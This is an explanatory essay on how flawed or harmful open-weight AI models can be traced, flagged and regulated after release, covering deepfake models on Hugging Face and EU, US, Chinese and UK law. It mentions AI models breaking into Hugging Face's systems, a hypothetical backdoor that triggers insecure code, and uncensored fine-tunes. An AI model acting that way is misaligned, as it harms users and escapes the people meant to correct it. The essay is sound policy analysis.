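Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced in May 2025 that it would ban models made to recreate the likeness of real people. It gave uploaders a short time before removing the files, and users organised on the chat service Discord to save them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that these users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face.

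That July, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* gave Hugging Face the addresses of particular models. The company itself then deleted some but not all of them, and did not ban the most active uploaders. Nearly a year later, Transformer's *Nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that most of those users still had accounts, although some or all of their content was gone. Many similar tools were still available. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* makes consent a central principle, including consent to how a model represents someone, so the company's policy isn't the obstacle.

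It isn't clear whether people made fewer fake images as a result. The 5,000 models are evidence that the supply moved, but not of how many users followed. Public download counts are no help here, since they go back only 30 days. *Economies of Open Intelligence* covers only models that were still online when the researchers collected their data, so it omits deleted models.

Demand was still high in 2026. The nonprofit AI Forensics tested nine popular image-editing models on Hugging Face and found that seven complied with requests to undress women, according to ThreatCluster's *Hugging Face Hosts AI Models Enabling Non-Consensual Deepfakes*. Of the user prompts it examined, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those were requests to undress someone. Nearly 7% targeted minors. Only 3% of the hosted demo apps it audited checked the images they produced. *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models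 generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) also covered the findings.

An editing model works from a photograph, so it doesn't need special training on the victim. Deleting every model of a particular actress would no longer stop someone from making fake nudes of her. Hugging Face could do more about the apps, because it runs them on its own site and can require a filter on each one.

### Identifying the affected copies

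A host that decides to remove a model or attach a warning to it has to find the copies. The simplest tool is a hash, a file fingerprint like those Anthropic publishes for its software findings. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character code. Identical files always have the same code, and the chance that two different files share one is negligible. A host can therefore block exact re-uploads automatically, even under a new name.

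Any change to the file defeats this method, because altering even one weight out of 753 billion gives a completely different fingerprint. Quantisation also changes the fingerprint, so a list of fingerprints for the 3,471 originals in 10a Labs' study would match none of the 8,164 compressed copies.

Another approach is to infer a model's ancestry from its weights. Fine-tuning usually moves each weight only a little, so a derivative still resembles its parent. Suppose a fine-tuner changes the weights in one layer by about 5% of their typical size, in ways unrelated to their original values. The correlation between the old and new weights is then

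1 / √(1 + 0.05²) ≈ 0.999.

Two models that different developers trained from scratch would have a correlation close to zero. With 16.8 million weights in the layer, chance would rarely move it more than about 0.0005 from zero. Quantisation preserves most of the resemblance.

Real methods are more elaborate, and Casper and colleagues report that researchers have used them to reconstruct models' family trees from weights alone. Comparing two models takes little compute, but mapping a whole hosting platform takes millions of comparisons. Current methods also work poorly on merges, which have several parents, and on models whose uploaders have disguised their origin. They mostly miss distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the outputs of another, because the two models needn't share any weights.

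Watermarks are marks that the developer adds on purpose. Some work by adjusting the model's choice of words as it writes, and anyone who runs the model can turn this off. Others are built into the weights, either as a faint pattern of added noise or as an unusual response to a secret prompt, which is in effect a harmless backdoor. Casper and colleagues cite tests in which quantisation, fine-tuning, merging or pruning (deleting some weights) could make watermarks in a model's text undetectable. Some noise patterns last longer but don't survive distillation. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) adds that people can forge the signals used to trace AI-generated content. If someone could forge a model's watermark, a host might delete the wrong model.

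Casper and colleagues checked the documents for 16 widely used open models and found no mention of watermarks or any other way to trace copies. Their survey gives no error rates for the tracing methods, but they warn that anyone using these methods must allow for false matches and misses.

Even a small error rate would matter at this scale. Seven weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, Hugging Face listed 139 derivatives. If a tracing tool found all of them but also wrongly matched 0.1% of 3.27 million other models, it would return about 3,270 false matches, and only 4% of its results would be correct. To keep false matches below ten, it could wrongly match no more than three in every million of those other models.

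Searching by name is a much cruder method. 10a Labs looked for words such as "uncensored", went through the uploads of known producers, and found 17,727 candidates. Its language model rejected 30.3% of them as false leads. The researchers didn't measure how often the language model was wrong, and they can't know how many models with bland names they missed.

### What an update notice would need

Many people with an affected copy would replace it if they knew about the problem. The host or the program that loads the file has to warn them.

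A useful first step would be a public record of each version, listing its fingerprint, its known flaws and the version that fixes them. The entry for DeepSeek-R1 could describe the insecure code that CrowdStrike found and list which later versions have been tested for it. The record has to be useful even when no new weights are released, because such releases are rare. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites research showing that maintainers change the weights less later in a model's life and mostly edit documentation and settings.

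If every derivative named its exact parent, the host could automatically copy a warning to all the descendants' pages. Many uploaders provide some of this information. 10a Labs couldn't identify the original model behind 777 (6.3%) of the 12,360 repositories it examined, mostly repackaged models with invented names. But knowing that a model comes from the Qwen family is less useful than knowing the exact version. Uploaders often leave other fields blank too. In an analysis of 159,000 models that *When Models Meet Users* cites, only 32% specified a licence and 14% disclosed their training data.

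Hugging Face could fill some of the gaps by testing new uploads that don't name a parent. If 2,200 models were added each day and 6.3% named no parent, it would have about 140 to test. Comparing each with the 1,000 most popular originals would take about 140,000 comparisons a day, far fewer than comparing every model on the site with every other.

People who have already downloaded a model are harder to reach. If the host requires users to log in and accept conditions before downloading, it can keep a list of them and email them. The email wouldn't reach someone who got a copy from Ollama or from a friend.

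The loading program could look up the file's fingerprint whenever it starts. Some companies wouldn't want to reveal which model they run, so the program could send only the first four characters of the fingerprint. Those characters have 65,536 possible combinations, so with one file for each of 3.27 million models, about 50 files would share any given combination. The host would return the warnings for all of these, and the program would select the one that matches the full fingerprint. A machine that never connects to the internet would still miss the warning.

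The program should show the warning and let the owner decide whether to install the new file, rather than install it automatically. If the victims' software had automatically fetched updates to the malicious models in November, people with the earlier files would have received the command that set off the attack. A developer's digital signature on each update would help, but it wouldn't protect against a dishonest developer or a stolen developer account.

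Some people will keep using the flawed version for months after a warning, so if the flaw is a backdoor, the notice should identify the file and tell people to replace it, but leave out the trigger.

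## What the law requires and allows after release

A host can warn people about a flawed model, but only the law can force them to stop using it. Most AI laws target the company that developed the model, but after an open release other people hold most of the copies. Four legal questions therefore matter: who must test an open model, who must report a serious flaw, who can order a correction or withdrawal, and who is legally responsible for a derivative. The EU has the most detailed rules on all four.

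### The EU's partial exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video. The developer must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

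A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence may skip the two kinds of documentation and the representative, but it still has to adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary. To qualify, it has to publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, and it can't charge for access. GLM-5.3-Flash, with its MIT licence, looks like it could qualify. The full GLM-5.3 may not, because its licence requires a security review for very large companies.

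Only the developer of a model with "systemic risk" has to test it for dangerous abilities, and the open-source exemption doesn't apply to such models. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, and protect the weights from theft. Protecting the weights serves little purpose once the developer has published them.

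By this measure, gpt-oss-120b probably falls outside the strict rules. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours of chip time to train it. If each chip performed about 10¹⁵ operations a second, close to the peak for an H100 at 16-bit precision, the total would be

2.1 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴.

Chips in real training runs usually run at less than half their peak speed. The official total may include other work, such as generating training data, so this isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the Act would not automatically have required the worst-case study that OpenAI published with the model.

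The amount of computing used to train a model is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, since Z.ai more than doubled its model's exploit-building score with post-training alone. The Commission can therefore also designate a smaller model if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

*Article 55* of the Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents, and possible corrections, to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by harm, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. If a tester finds a backdoor before anyone has used it, the developer has to deal with the risk but may have no incident to report. The tester has no duty to report the backdoor. However, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes new complaint channels for the public, companies that build on a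 model, and whistleblowers.

Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, so its developer has this extra time. OpenAI released gpt-oss three days after the cut-off, so the extension does not cover it.

### Who answers for a modified model in the EU

Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If nobody outside the company knows the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ for any other, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

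A third of gpt-oss-120b's training compute is 700,000 hours of chip time, or about $2.1 million at $3 an hour. Fine-tuning away a model's refusals takes much less, so the makers of the thousands of uncensored models on Hugging Face are far below that limit. Even someone who passed it would only have to document their own changes.

The Commission chose a high limit so that most people could build on existing models without regulatory work. Its guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently. The original developer keeps some responsibility for derivatives, because a company with a systemic-risk model has to assess the risks that may come from the model's use. For an open model, that probably requires testing what happens after somebody fine-tunes it.

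Compensation falls under a separate law, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024), which treats software as a product. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. A company that substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market is liable as its manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who uploads a flawed merge would normally not be liable, but a company that sells a medical chatbot built on that merge would be.

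### What the Commission can order

Under *Article 88*, only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, although national authorities may ask it to act. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model and fine the developer. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €300 million for a company with €10 billion in turnover, and €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million.

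Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to comply with the documentation rules, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first discuss the problem with the developer, and the Commission can make binding any promises the developer offers in those talks. These measures are requests, but the Act lets the Commission fine a developer that ignores them.

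An order to withdraw an open model may do little more than take down the developer's own page and end its hosted service. Özcan and colleagues point out that the EU's voluntary code of practice states that such models are hard to monitor after release, and instead encourages safeguards beforehand and clear warnings to the companies that build on them.

The Commission also has few people for this work. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Commission can bring in independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, according to a recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. These experts can easily obtain open-weight models.

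A newer rule applies according to a system's purpose. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content depicting people who haven't consented, 高 reports. The ban gives authorities a legal basis for acting against the kind of image tools that moved from Civitai to Hugging Face, regardless of how much computing went into them.

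### American law: reports in California, bans in Washington

CAISI has no comparable powers. Its parent agency, NIST, does not regulate companies, so CAISI can publish a damaging assessment of GLM-5.2 but can't make Z.ai fix the problems it finds. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable federal framework for developing or deploying open-weight models, only NIST's voluntary guidance.

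California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They must publish a report when they release such a model, including by making its weights public. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

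Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public can also report incidents. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from the larger developers, but the law gives nobody the power to order that a model be corrected or withdrawn. By the rough estimate above, gpt-oss-120b used less than a tenth of the computing needed for the law to apply to it.

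The federal government has instead acted on where a model comes from. In October 2026 it published an order telling civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order dates from July, relies on a 2018 supply-chain security law, and excludes national security systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Agencies can ask for exceptions. Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026) reports that China objected to the ban.

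The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". On a plain reading, this would include Perplexity's and Microsoft's retrained versions of R1. The American order applies based only on which model was modified, whereas the EU rule depends on how much computing went into the modification. Neither rule depends on whether the modified model is safer than the original.

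Two Republican committee chairs want to extend this approach. Their report of 20 November 2026 examines how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, use Chinese open-weight models. The most restrictive of its 12 recommendations would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Others call for an American open-weight programme, systematic testing of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product.

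The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to replace. But it also says in the foreword that derivatives are far harder to trace than equipment, because someone can download a model once, rename it and build it into other products. The difficulty of tracing derivatives is a good argument for the bill of materials, but it also makes the proposed ban hard to enforce until such lists exist, since a contractor may not know that a tool it bought contains a version of Qwen.

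The recommendations are not law. In September, Congress was advancing a separate bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

An American harmed by a derivative model would mostly have to rely on state negligence and product liability law. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove that the defendant was at fault or the product was defective. The Apache licence on gpt-oss also disclaims liability as far as the law allows.

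### Chinese rules on services and exports

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023). They apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues note that they focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights more than on testing for unexpected behaviour.

The Measures regulate companies that offer a service to the public in China. A service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. A company that finds its service producing illegal content must stop it, correct the problem (for instance by retraining the model) and report to the authorities. This is close to a duty to repair, and it falls on whoever runs the service, even if the model is a derivative of someone else's. The Measures do not cover a laboratory that uses a model only for its own research.

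These rules can make a model worse by another country's standards. A European newspaper would consider DeepSeek-R1's slogans about Taiwan a flaw, but a Chinese service that removed them could be breaking the law.

In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

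The exemption lets weights that are already public go on circulating, but corrected weights would be a new release. If the model is on the list, a Chinese developer might need a licence or a registration before publishing them abroad. Simplified licensing might take only days, but during that time people overseas could download only the flawed version.

### The UK's rules on child abuse imagery

When Özcan and colleagues reviewed UK law in July 2025, the country had no law specifically for open-weight models, although the government was preparing an AI bill. UK AISI tests closed models with their developers' cooperation and open models by downloading them.

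The UK has taken a more direct approach to child abuse imagery. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, sets out an offence of possessing, making, adapting or supplying an AI tool made or adapted to create sexual abuse images of children, punishable by up to five years in prison. This covers anyone who fine-tunes an image model for that purpose, passes it on or keeps a copy. The offence does not depend on how much computing was used or on finding the original developer. A general image model that could produce such images, but that nobody has adapted to do so, is a harder case.

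British law makes it a crime to create child sexual abuse images, even to test whether a model can produce them. In November 2025 the government announced an amendment that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to run these tests under safeguards, so that developers could find the problem before release. An academic or volunteer without this authorisation who ran the same test on a downloaded model would still risk prosecution, and should use harmless stand-ins instead. Parts of a British act often apply only once ministers bring them into force, so even an authorised tester has to check which provisions have taken effect.

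### One flaw in several countries

Suppose a company in Shenzhen publishes an open-weight coding model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Testers in Canada find a backdoor that makes it write insecure code when a certain phrase appears. By then an American host and a German university offer the weights, a French company has lightly fine-tuned them for its own product, and copies are running in offices around the world.

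| Copy | Order that could reach it | What limits the order |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own page | The Commission can ask for a correction or withdrawal and fine a refusal | The company may have no money or staff in the EU |
| A public service in China | Chinese regulators can require the operator to correct it | The Measures are mainly about illegal content, and a backdoor in code may not count |
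| The American host's page | No order under SB 53 or from CAISI | The host can remove it voluntarily |
| The German university's mirror | The Commission's request is addressed to the developer, not the university | A court could act if the file itself were illegal |
| The French company's version | Too little retraining to make the company a provider | It may have to pay if its product injures a customer |
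| A US civilian agency's copy | A removal order like the one for DeepSeek | The government would first have to issue one for this developer |
| A private American company's copy | None, unless Congress or a regulator acts | It may lose federal contracts if the House proposals become law |
| A laptop in Brazil with no internet connection | None of these | Nobody may know it exists |

The EU's power over the developer depends partly on who counts as the provider. If a foreign developer has clearly excluded the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there takes on the provider's role, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The Commission then has a company it can act against. A small European company could therefore inherit duties for a model it didn't train, so it should read the licence before using the weights.

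National authorities might one day act against the French product as a high-risk AI system if it is used in a field such as hiring or medicine. But the EU has postponed the rules for some high-risk systems until December 2027 and for those built into regulated products until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

The US government also has a wider power over foreign technology. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling or updating its antivirus software in the US. Users had a reason to switch because antivirus software soon becomes less useful without updates. Downloaded weights keep working for years, so the same ban on the Shenzhen company would have little effect on people who already had its model, and might stop them from getting the repair.

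No order in the table requires anyone to tell the other countries. The Canadians would have to tell them themselves, through the voluntary channels that testers already use.

### Stronger duties and the risk of deterring release

The argument for stronger duties starts with the gaps in that table. A duty to test before release applies while the developer still has every copy, whereas an order issued afterwards misses many of them. Özcan and colleagues add that one company can publish the kind of model another has judged too dangerous to release, and that outsiders can't check whether a company followed its own safety policy. They propose making openness depend on demonstrated safety, with stricter conditions for more capable models. Bengio and colleagues report that most risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law.

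Officials also learn about problems late. When two of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the EU found out from a company blog post, according to a reported complaint by Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act. Harm can also cross borders. The House Homeland Security Committee describes attacks on several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026 in which the attacker reportedly used an open-source Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

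The objection to heavy duties is that a developer can always comply by publishing nothing. Such duties would most burden universities and small companies, whose models are the least dangerous and the most useful for research. The EU's thresholds largely avoid this problem. Training takes about six operations per weight for each word piece, so the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained for *Deep Ignorance*, with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion word pieces, needed about 2.3 × 10²² operations, under a quarter of the level at which the EU's rules for general-purpose models normally begin to apply.

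It is more reasonable to hold the company that sells a derivative responsible for it, as the EU's liability directive does, than to make the original developer liable for every derivative. The seller chose the model and can test its own version. Making developers liable for every derivative would be a much stronger deterrent, but OpenAI could not have tested all 139 derivatives of gpt-oss-120b that appeared in the model's first seven weeks, or stopped anyone from making more. The developer should still answer for what it could have foreseen, including how easily someone can strip the model's safeguards.

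Bans based on a model's origin can interfere with testing. CAISI belongs to a civilian department, so it would presumably now need an exception to run DeepSeek's weights again. The House chairs want such models tested systematically, which would be impossible if every agency had to delete them. These bans should include an exception for testers from the start.

Bengio and colleagues warn that governments that act too early can lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm. Open weights make waiting riskier, because a later law can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. This favours requiring serious tampering tests now for the few models near the frontier, and leaving small models and good-faith testers alone. Such a requirement would still apply only to developers that a government can regulate, and people in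 Europe can download a model within an hour of its release elsewhere.
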